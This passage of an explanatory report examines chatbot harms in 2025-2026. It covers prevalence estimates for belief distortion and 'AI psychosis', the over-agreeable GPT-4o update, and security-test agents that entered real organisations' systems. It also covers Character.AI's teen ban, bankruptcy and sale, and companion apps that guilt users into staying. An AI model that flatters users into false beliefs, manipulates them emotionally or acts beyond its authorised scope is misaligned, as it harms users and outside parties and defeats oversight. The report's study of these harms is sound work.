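Even low rates may add up to many cases. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily at Claude's rate. It is doubtful that this rate applies to other chatbots, however, because it depends heavily on what people talk about. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of Claude's use. If personal conversations had a rate of 8% and all others a rate of 1%, the overall rate would be 1.7% if a tenth of conversations were personal and 4.5% if half were. A companion chatbot could therefore have a much higher rate than Claude even if it answered each type of question as well as Claude does.

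Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can matter a great deal when the top level is rare. If 1% of conversations were moderate and 0.05% severe, mistaking 3% of the moderate ones for severe would raise the severe rate to 0.08%. Claude was also grading Claude's answers, so the grader may have missed the same problems as the model that wrote them.

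In a different set of conversations, those on which users had submitted feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matched the release of two new Claude models, but the researchers could not establish a cause. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have confided in AI more as they came to trust it. The rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it is weak evidence that Claude became more dangerous for the average user.

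### A survey of acquaintances

Psychiatrist Scott Alexander tried to estimate the rate of "AI psychosis" without access to any company's data in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He surveyed 4,156 readers without telling them the subject in advance, and asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% reported at least one case, for a total of 77.

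To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 such people:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 = about 1 in 8,000

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year. As a check, he asked the same readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. The answers implied that 1.2% were named Michael and 0.3% had an identical twin, against true rates of about 1.3% and 0.4%. So the assumption of 150 people seems reasonable. But a friend may hide a delusion, unlike a name, so the survey probably missed some cases.

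Other errors could have pushed the estimate up. Readers who had seen articles about AI psychosis may have applied the label to a friend who was merely odd. Alexander judged that 6 of the 66 cases with a clear description did not involve psychosis; some of those people treated an AI as a romantic partner. He also treated the 77 cases as one year's worth because chatbots had been popular for about a year. If the cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high.

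He sorted the remaining 60 cases by the person's history:

| History and outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had a major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and developed strange ideas but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group, which frightens people most, made up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander put the strict rate at about 1 in 100,000 a year. With only six cases, the count could easily have been three or ten by chance.

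Some of the six may also have become ill for other reasons. In 2019, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues combined studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 623,400 people would have roughly 170 new cases a year, most of which would occur even without chatbots. It would not be surprising if 6 of those 170 people had been using a chatbot heavily when they fell ill. Alexander's strict rate is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on the cases his readers noticed in which a chatbot was the only trigger.

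### The wave that did not reach the clinic

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who specialises in psychosis, read about AI psychosis in the news and expected a wave of patients. It never came. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, he explains that the press applies one label to several situations. A chatbot may trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it, which he calls the catalyst role. It may also worsen an existing illness, or encourage a person's risky plans as they develop. Or a person who is already becoming ill may form delusions about the chatbot, as others have about radio and television, and would probably develop schizophrenia without it.

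Torous calls the catalyst role "very rare" and says his field generally agrees that patients aren't arriving at hospital and blaming AI. This is useful evidence because it comes from people who would see the worst cases. But someone whose chatbot has confirmed his belief that the neighbours are spying on him will complain about the neighbours, so a doctor may not learn about the chatbot without asking.

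Psychiatrists would also struggle to notice a real but small effect in their own clinics. An area of 500,000 people would normally have about 135 new cases of psychosis a year. At Alexander's strict rate of 1 in 100,000, chatbots would add 5. No psychiatrist could notice that increase by impression alone, because the number of patients varies more than that from year to year. Torous's experience is therefore strong evidence against a large wave, but much weaker evidence against a rate as low as Alexander's.

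### Milder than the headlines, and more common

These counts suggest that the news overrepresents suicide and underrepresents more ordinary harms. Suicide was the outcome in more than half of the articles that Chung and colleagues could code. In Anthropic's data, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs about what another person was thinking or feeling. It might, for example, assure someone that a former partner still loved them. People who acted on such answers cancelled subscriptions, sent angry messages or ended relationships. Some lost money or ran into legal trouble. These harms can be serious for the person affected, but few would make a news story.

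The press misses most cases. Chung and colleagues found 36 in their sample of news articles, while the readers of a single blog knew of 77. At Alexander's looser rate, a country of 100 million people would have 10,000 cases a year. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, there would still be 1,000. The news sample was not meant to be a full list, but even a complete search of the world's newspapers would be unlikely to find that many.

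### Why one failure can reveal more than one offence

A single chatbot transcript can reveal a fault present in every copy of a model, and most of a chatbot's users talk to copies of the same one. If it gives one person a dangerous answer, it may give a similar answer to anyone who writes in a similar way. When a teenager broke a window at Clacton, by contrast, the police learned very little about the thousands of others in town, because each had a separate upbringing and made separate decisions.

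It can't reveal how often people run into the fault. Suppose that a model answers a certain kind of message dangerously 20% of the time, and that such a message appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations. With 100 million conversations a day, the result would be:

100,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 20% = 200 dangerous answers a day

One well-documented case could alert the company to the 20%. To estimate the 200, someone would have to search a large sample of conversations.

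The clearest example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Many users soon noticed that the model agreed with almost anything, and they posted screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and congratulated a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The screenshots were poor evidence by ordinary standards, because people had picked out the most ridiculous answers they could find, but the model was in fact too agreeable.

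The problem had not shown up in OpenAI's own averages. In its 2 May explanation, the company wrote that its standard tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. One cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tended to reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues later found the same tendency among Claude's users, who gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that relied only on satisfaction scores could therefore mistake a fault for an improvement.

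The shared model also makes failures easier to correct. A company can replace a model for all its users within days, as OpenAI did in April, whereas no magistrate could change the behaviour of every Mod overnight. News coverage therefore goes out of date quickly. A transcript from 2024 is weak evidence about a chatbot in late 2026, although it will still appear in court reports and lists of incidents.

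This argument has limits. A model's answers vary partly at random and also depend on what the user wrote earlier and what the service remembers about them. A company may also run several models at once. A fault that appears after a thousand messages will affect only people who write that much, and they may be unusual in other ways. Still, a single case is stronger evidence of a wider problem in a chatbot than in a crowd of teenagers.

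### More incidents, or more searching?

A sudden series of reports in the summer of 2026 shows how a count can rise when people start looking for cases. These cases involved AI agents in security tests rather than conversations with the public. Companies test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by asking it to break into an imaginary organisation's computers. In several tests, the model had internet access and entered a real organisation's systems. The dates below come mostly from a running log of such incidents kept by Willison (2026), a software developer, and from Anthropic.

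| Company | When it happened | When it became public | What came before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 21 July | The affected company, Hugging Face, had reported an intrusion |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Not given | Early August | A news site reported it |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | 9 September | Anthropic found records that its first search had missed |
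| Google, three incidents | May | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* asked about them |

The order in which the incidents became public mainly reflects who searched, who asked and who decided to publish. This is close to what Cohen meant by sensitisation, although these incidents were real, unlike the gas attacks in Mattoon. The earliest incident, from January, was one of the last to become public. Google had known about its three since July but decided that they didn't warrant an announcement, because the model stopped once it recognised a real company and did no harm. Because a new company disclosed incidents every few weeks, someone following the news might have concluded that AI systems were getting out of control that summer.

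Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500 (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The two affected organisations it had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. Without the review, the public count of such incidents at Anthropic would have stayed at zero.

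Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to the original tests. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Since this search was more than 3,000 times larger than the first, the result is good evidence that Anthropic had already found nearly all its worst cases. The incident rate depends heavily on the denominator. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million.

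The statements by Meta and Google that Willison quotes don't give the number of test runs, so they don't allow a similar calculation. The UK government's AI Security Institute did publish that number. In 122 runs of two tests in July, it found 19 instances of agents taking unauthorised actions on the live internet. That result looks alarming by comparison, but the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It also counted unsuccessful attempts, whereas Anthropic counted only successful intrusions.

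The incidents were less independent than they looked. The testing company Irregular had run the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, as well as a second OpenAI case. Anthropic and Meta both blamed a misconfigured test environment, so the failures were partly one supplier's repeated mistake.

Databases can inflate the number further. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries dated 6 August that appear to describe the same Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes changes to another company's systems and classes them as harm. Software generated both summaries. Anyone counting entries would record two incidents, only one of them harmful.

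The reports came so close together mainly because companies had started to look, but the underlying problem may also have been getting worse. Anthropic began testing Claude's hacking skills in February 2025, and all four of its incidents date from 2026, when its models were much more capable. That pattern fits a growing danger, provided that the search covered the 2025 tests equally well.

Counts of ordinary chatbot failures could soon rise in the same way. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog using AI judges to look for faults across millions of conversations, including faults that users did not seem to notice.

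### What people believe about the rate

None of the studies above directly measured whether press coverage makes chatbot harm seem more common than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic examined conversations, Alexander asked readers about cases they knew of, and the 2023 Dutch survey did not ask how often chatbots harm people. Torous's experience is a small example of the effect, since the news led even a specialist to expect many more patients than he saw, but one psychiatrist's experience can't show how the public responds.

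Research on other dangers makes it plausible that many people overestimate how common AI harm is. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people died each year from various causes. Respondents judged homicide to be about as common as stroke, which killed about eleven times as many people. A year later, Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two American newspapers and found a similar bias towards violent and dramatic ones. They couldn't tell whether the coverage had shaped readers' beliefs or both reflected what people find interesting.

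An experiment could settle that point for chatbots. Researchers could give one group articles about a death linked to a chatbot, a second group the same articles with the number of users added, and a third group articles on something else. Each person would then estimate how many of every 100,000 users come to serious harm in a year. A difference between the groups would show that coverage changes beliefs, but it would not show which estimate was most accurate, because nobody yet has a reliable figure for the harm that chatbots cause.

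## October 2025 to October 2026: How companies and governments responded

Companies and governments acted without waiting for a reliable figure on how common harm was. Character.AI went furthest, ending open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. It filed for bankruptcy less than a year later. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but added parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. California passed a law on companion chatbots, two US senators proposed barring minors from them, and several states sued.

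### A year of filters at Character.AI

Character.AI tried narrower measures first. In October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, it introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Parents filed a second suit that December. Days later, the company described a separate AI model that would steer teenagers away from suggestive material, and a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide-prevention line.

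The company also promised parental controls. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the parents in both lawsuits said they hadn't known their children used the app. The feature that arrived in March 2025 would not have helped them much. Parents could receive reports on a teenager's activity only if the teenager switched the feature on, and the teenager could withdraw access at any time, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025).

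Journalists kept finding characters that the filters had missed. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) lists several. The BBC found chatbots imitating two dead British teenagers, and *Fortune* found some based on Garcia's son. In October 2025, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had logged more than 3,000 conversations and continued to flirt with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

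### The end of open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced its ban on 29 October 2025. In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025), the company cited "recent news reports" and regulators' questions about what teenagers might read and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Acknowledging the second concern was a significant concession after a year of filters, because a chatbot that never writes anything sexual or violent can still take up hours of a lonely teenager's day.

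Until the cut-off on 25 November, the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. The first limit was mild relative to reported average use. In September, Garcia (2025) had told senators, citing public reporting, that users averaged a little over two hours a day on the platform. After the cut-off, minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

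The estimate that the ban would affect about 10% of users relies on the ages users reported. The chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, told the *New York Times* that the platform had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% reported being under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Children who had lied about their age were not counted as minors and would escape the ban unless the company's new age checks caught them.

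The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that many children got around Character.AI's restriction on open-ended chats, which they could still reach by entering a false birthdate. It also alleges that the new Stories feature let minors set up explicit, romantic and violent scenes. Kentucky filed the complaint on 8 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that it was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits that same month.

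### What bankrupted the company

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Colin Adams, its chief executive, told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) adds that he cited legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits.

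Adams's declaration also shows how much the business cost to run. These monthly figures come from 404 Media's account of the declaration, as Bot Mutiny reports them. The 2026 averages are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | about $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
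| Highest revenue ever, from all sources | $5.3 million |
| Loss as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Suppose the company had spent nothing on lawyers in 2026 and had matched its best month for revenue every month. Computing and salaries alone would still have left it short:

7.0 + 2.5 − 5.3 = $4.2 million a month

The losses also began before the bad publicity. Garcia did not sue until October 2024, and computing that year cost more than two and a half times the most the company ever earned in a month. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

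Bad press had not destroyed demand for companion chatbots either. They earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

Character.AI had roughly 12 million monthly users in October 2026, according to KQED, down from the 20 million Anand had given a year earlier. If the two figures are comparable, the drop of 8 million is about four times the number of users who had said they were minors, so the ban can't directly explain most of it. Adults may have left because of the advertising the company introduced in mid-2025, its switch to cheaper AI models, the age checks, better rivals or the bad publicity.

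Legal trouble may still have decided when the company failed. A start-up that loses money survives only while investors fund it, and Koebler argues that continued funding separates OpenAI and Anthropic, which have repeatedly raised new money, from Character.AI. If fear of lawsuits put investors off, it could have done more damage than the legal bills. But investors might also have refused because the company had never covered its computing costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that bad press destroyed the business.

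### A sale without the children's accounts

Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The app, with its users' accounts and chats, went to a separate auction. On 14 October, Oregon and other states asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*).

A month later, Character.AI chose a one-day-old company called Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the bidder offered $10 million and that the judge made Character.AI reveal who was behind it, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella,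 2026). By their count, 2.1 million of more than 21 million American accounts belonged to minors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other payment, according to Character.AI's 2 December post, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expected to complete them around the end of the month.

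If the court approves, the app will stay open under its new owner. The company says the sale will not include accounts of users under 18 or any data from those accounts. That would go further than the 2025 ban, which let teenagers keep their accounts. But the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, so the chats of a 14-year-old who registered as an adult could still go to the buyer.

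### OpenAI's safeguards for minors

OpenAI launched parental controls in late September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as voice and memory. The teenager can undo the link, but the parent receives a notice, which makes these controls stronger than Character.AI's reports. The controls still work only if the parent knows about the app and the teenager agrees to the link.

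Age estimation doesn't depend on parents. OpenAI announced it on 16 September 2025, the day Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, and began using it widely in January 2026. The software estimates age from signals such as when and how someone uses ChatGPT. If the signals suggest that the user is under 18, or are inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter rules that limit graphic material and prohibit romantic role-play. An adult placed under these rules by mistake can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document. In August 2026, OpenAI launched the version for teenagers that Common Sense Media later tested and criticised.

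Age estimation raises false alarms, just as crisis detection does. If 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the software identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 90 of the 900 adults for minors, half of the people under the stricter rules will be adults. OpenAI could misclassify fewer adults by requiring stronger evidence that a user is a minor, but the software would then miss more minors.

### Laws, bills and state lawsuits

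California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243 in October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. Besides the protocol for suicidal users, the law requires a companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can claim at least $1,000 per violation.

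The law does not bar minors from companion chatbots. The three-hour reminder would not reach a child who talks to one for two hours every night, and it will probably reach few minors overall, since OpenAI found that under 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours without a break.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a much stricter federal proposal, the GUARD Act, on 28 October 2025, the day before Character.AI's ban. As introduced, the bill would make companies verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions. It would also criminalize offering minors a chatbot that encourages suicide or solicits sexual conduct, with fines of up to $100,000.

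The states relied on existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) by the news site Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints include claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits could impose new safeguards only if the states win or OpenAI settles.

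### Did coverage cause the responses?

The best evidence that coverage mattered is Character.AI's reference to news reports, but companies choose such words carefully. The company didn't mention the lawsuits in that passage, perhaps because crediting them with the change might have looked like admitting fault. Anand also told the news site Mashable that the ban was not a response to specific safety concerns. He said that the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers were unknown, and he referred to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations can become unpredictable. That acknowledgement had come within a day of the Raines' suit, so the suit against OpenAI may have helped shape Character.AI's explanation.

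The order of events gives some further help:

| Response | Date | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI limits sexual chat for minors | October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day |
| Character.AI describes its model for teenagers | December 2024 | More parents had sued days earlier |
| OpenAI announces parental controls | September 2025 | The Raines had sued a week earlier |
| Character.AI announces its ban | 29 October 2025 | Press investigations, a federal inquiry, a Senate hearing and the GUARD Act |
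| Kentucky sues Character.AI | January 2026 | 42 attorneys general had written to AI companies a month earlier |

The first three responses, all filters or controls, came immediately after lawsuits. The timing doesn't prove that the suits caused them, since building a new model takes longer than a few days. Eight months after Garcia sued, Character Technologies was still resisting in court. MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025) describes the company's argument in June 2025 that users have a constitutional right to receive what a chatbot writes. Four months later, the company stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

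In those four months, the Raines sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, began questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. Garcia testified, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published its report on the Epstein chatbot. More families had also sued, and the judge's decision in May to let most of Garcia's claims proceed had made the lawsuits a greater threat to Character.AI. The ban could have resulted from legal risk, political pressure or both.

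People close to the dispute disagree about what mattered most. Andy Burrows runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a girl who died after viewing suicide material online. In BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, he credited "sustained pressure from the media and politicians". In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, instead traced the public outcry to the litigation.

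Garcia's and the Raines' suits became national news almost at once, so nobody can observe what they would have achieved without coverage. Officials sometimes responded without a lawsuit, as when Italy issued its 2023 order on Replika after press tests of the app. The press also supplied evidence to officials. Garcia cited public reporting on how long people used Character.AI in her testimony, and Kentucky's complaint cites the *Washington Post*, *Variety* and the broadcaster NPR, mainly for background on the company and its founders.

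Journalism had its clearest but narrowest effect when Character.AI took down the Epstein chatbot and others after reporters flagged them. The likeliest account of the larger measures is that lawsuits started the process, and coverage helped turn it into a political issue and probably brought the ban forward. The evidence doesn't support the claim that alarming stories alone forced the ban.

### Too strict, or too late and too weak?

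Some people thought the restrictions went too far or might go too far. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would in effect ban minors from using conversational AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed the GUARD Act partly because it would require adults to prove their age to use a chatbot. Character.AI had warned in its June 2025 appeal request that treating chatbot output as unprotected could affect millions of Americans. Farley defended the company's ban as a private choice about whom to talk to, which differs from a government rule.

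Most of the public criticism of Character.AI's ban was that it came too late or did too little. Internet Matters, a British online-safety group, said protections should have been there from the start. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, called the decision "belated" and urged Congress to ban such chatbots for children, according to IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots* (2025). Garcia said the age checks were meaningless unless the company explained how they would work. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families, objected that the ban left the design unchanged for adults, some of whom are also vulnerable. But Matthew Bergman, another of the families' lawyers, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way.

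Critics who say the measures came late have the stronger case. Character.AI had offered open-ended chat to teenagers for about three years, and it spent the last of those years adding filters that it then judged insufficient. It is harder to say whether a complete ban was proportionate, because nobody has published how often its teenage users came to harm or how often the chats helped them.

A ban that relies on the birthdate users enter would block a 17-year-old who writes harmless adventure stories and gives her real age, but not a 13-year-old who lies. Jain warned that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on a character might also hurt them. The social media consultant Matt Navarra told the BBC that Character.AI now had to build something teenagers would still want to use, or they might move to less safe alternatives.

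## 2025 and 2026: Where restricted users went

Navarra worried about teenagers who lose access to a chatbot. People may also leave a monitored service because news of deaths frightens them, or because they dislike a company checking their conversations. The reason affects where they go next. A frightened user would probably look for something safer or give up chatbots, while a user who has lost romantic role-play may look for a site that still offers it.

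To measure switching after a publicised failure, researchers would have to record which services people used beforehand and follow them for months afterwards. The studies of Replika and of Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023 did not do this. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly interviews, forum posts and user totals, which can show that some people switched but not what share did.

### Fear raised by the news

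ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026, while lawsuits by the Raines and other families were in the news. This suggests that stories about deaths did not drive a large share of people away from chatbots. Some people may still have left out of fear, since the total would also rise by 100 million if 20 million users left and 120 million joined. Character.AI did shrink, but its age checks, advertising and cheaper models could explain that as well as fear could.

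News coverage can also lead a user to help. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published in *The Observer*, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. In spring 2025, he spent hours at a time talking to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and came to believe it was alive. He ended up in a psychiatric hospital, and his doctors now think his chatbot use led to the episode. After he recovered, he came across an article about The Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences. He called its founder, then told his mental health worker what he had learned. One case can't show how most readers react, but here coverage did the opposite of what critics fear.

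Fear could still do harm if parents fear the wrong service. In October 2026, after Common Sense Media tested the teenage version of ChatGPT, parents could read Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) or Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (2026). A small companion site that nobody had tested would have no such headlines. A parent might therefore take ChatGPT away from a child who then finds something worse. Learning how often that happens would require a survey of families.

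### Teenagers after the Character.AI ban

The clearest evidence of people looking for replacements comes from users who lost access. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, many of them were distressed. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* (2025), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes one teenager who cried "for days" and a 13-year-old who felt she was losing her memories with the characters. Another had used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. The company gave teenagers time to download their chats, which may have eased the loss but could also help someone rebuild a character on another site.

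Other teenagers were partly relieved. That month, the technology news site TechCrunch quoted a Reddit user who was angry about the ban but happy that it might finally end an addiction. Another young user was disappointed but thought the company was right, because people their age were getting addicted.

Matt Namvarpour, Afsaneh Razi and colleagues had found something similar before the ban. In 2025, they analysed 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many described lost sleep, worse schoolwork and failed attempts to stop. Those who did stop often said they had recognised the harm, become busier offline or run into new restrictions on the platform. So a restriction can help a user who already wants to quit. But people who post about their dependence are not typical users, and some who said they had stopped may have started again.

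These accounts suggest that the same person can feel both grief and relief, so the number of angry posts would be a poor measure of how many users moved elsewhere.

### The developers who recruited them

In a June 2026 inquiry, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers. After the ban, teenagers filled Reddit threads with requests for alternatives, and small developers replied by advertising their own sites.

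| Site | Users, according to the developer | How the developer promoted it |
|---|---|---|
| Seewa AI | Nearly 400 | Through a list of more than 40 Reddit pages, and on the chat service Discord |
| HereHaven | No total given; mostly aged about 16 to 25 | Aimed at people leaving Character.AI |
| OpenCharacter | 100,000 | Reddit comments and a few paid TikTok influencers |
| AICHIKI | No total given; minimum age raised from 13 to 16 | On Reddit |

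Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, was open about trying to profit from Character.AI's departing users: "You'd be stupid not to, right?" Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said that users from Character.AI communities arrived almost immediately, and that he gained his first 10,000 users largely by commenting on a few Reddit posts. Recruiting evidently takes little effort when so many people are asking for a replacement in the same place.

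A teenager who fails Character.AI's age check can often enter one of these sites by ticking a box. The developers have little commercial reason to change that. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs AICHIKI with his wife, told the Bureau that stronger age checks would drive users away. On these sites, the Bureau found a character looking for a "perfect suicide partner" and others built around incest, bullying or coercion.

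The large sites are no better than the small ones in some respects. The Bureau cites research by Julian De Freitas, who co-wrote the Replika study, on how six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI, responded when users said goodbye. In 1,200 such exchanges, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A teenager who leaves Character.AI for a small site may therefore meet the same pressure to stay, with fewer filters.

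The developers' figures aren't enough to determine what share of excluded users moved. By Character.AI's figures, the ban shut out at most about 2 million declared minors. Seewa AI and OpenCharacter together have about 100,400 users. If all of them were excluded teenagers, that would be roughly 5% of 2 million. The true share could be lower, because many of these users may be adults or have come from somewhere else, or much higher, because there are dozens of other small sites and some larger rivals.

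### What UK traffic can and can't show

The Bureau also reports a much larger figure from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. An analysis of 110 AI companion sites put visits from the UK at 46 million to 91 million a month.

The estimate counts visits, so the number of people depends on how often each one visited. It would be 1.5 million to 3 million if each visited daily, or 30 times a month, and about 11 million to 21 million if each visited once a week. The second range would be surprising in a country of about 69 million, so frequent visits by a smaller group seem more likely.

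The estimate shows that companion sites have a large British audience, but not that restrictions created it. To show that, researchers would need monthly figures for each site from before and after November 2025, preferably broken down by age. A rise at small sites that matched a fall at Character.AI would be good evidence of switching, especially if there was no such change in countries without the restriction. Even then, some of the newcomers might never have used Character.AI.

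Demand might also outlast any single site. Cristina López G, a former analyst at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, told the Bureau that "you don't eliminate demand" by passing laws, and that some users teach one another to build chatbots without safeguards. This is a reason to expect some switching, but it doesn't show how much.

### Users who dislike being watched

Some people leave because of the monitoring itself, and the press may contribute by reporting on it. When OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it might pass some conversations to the police, Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* described users as "rattled", which doesn't show how many objected or left. A year later, Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. Users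 who learn that strangers may read their private confessions might not care whether the purpose is to improve models or to find people in danger.

The objection may be strongest among the people monitoring is meant to protect. According to *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, an unsigned web essay, nearly half of those who use chatbots for mental health choose them because they fear human judgement. The figure is weak, second-hand evidence, but the motive is easy to understand. OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme is optional, but it may remind these users that staff can read what they write.

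These users can also lose protection while staying on ChatGPT. If they stopped mentioning their suicidal thoughts, no classifier would flag them, and they wouldn't appear in counts of users who switched tools.

OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company can't read them, and to rely on automated systems to detect danger. Only the most serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a small team of reviewers. If this works, people who object to human reviewers would have less reason to leave, but more of the protection would depend on software, which raises false alarms and misses some cases.

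Moving to a small site is a poor way to avoid being watched, because the owner may read everything. Noé Campo, the developer of Seewa AI, could see users' chats and uploaded photographs, and the site had tagged about a third of the photographs as "intimate". "It's scary how much people trust websites and send sensitive data," he told the Bureau. A person who wants privacy would do better to run a model at home.

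### Why people run models at home

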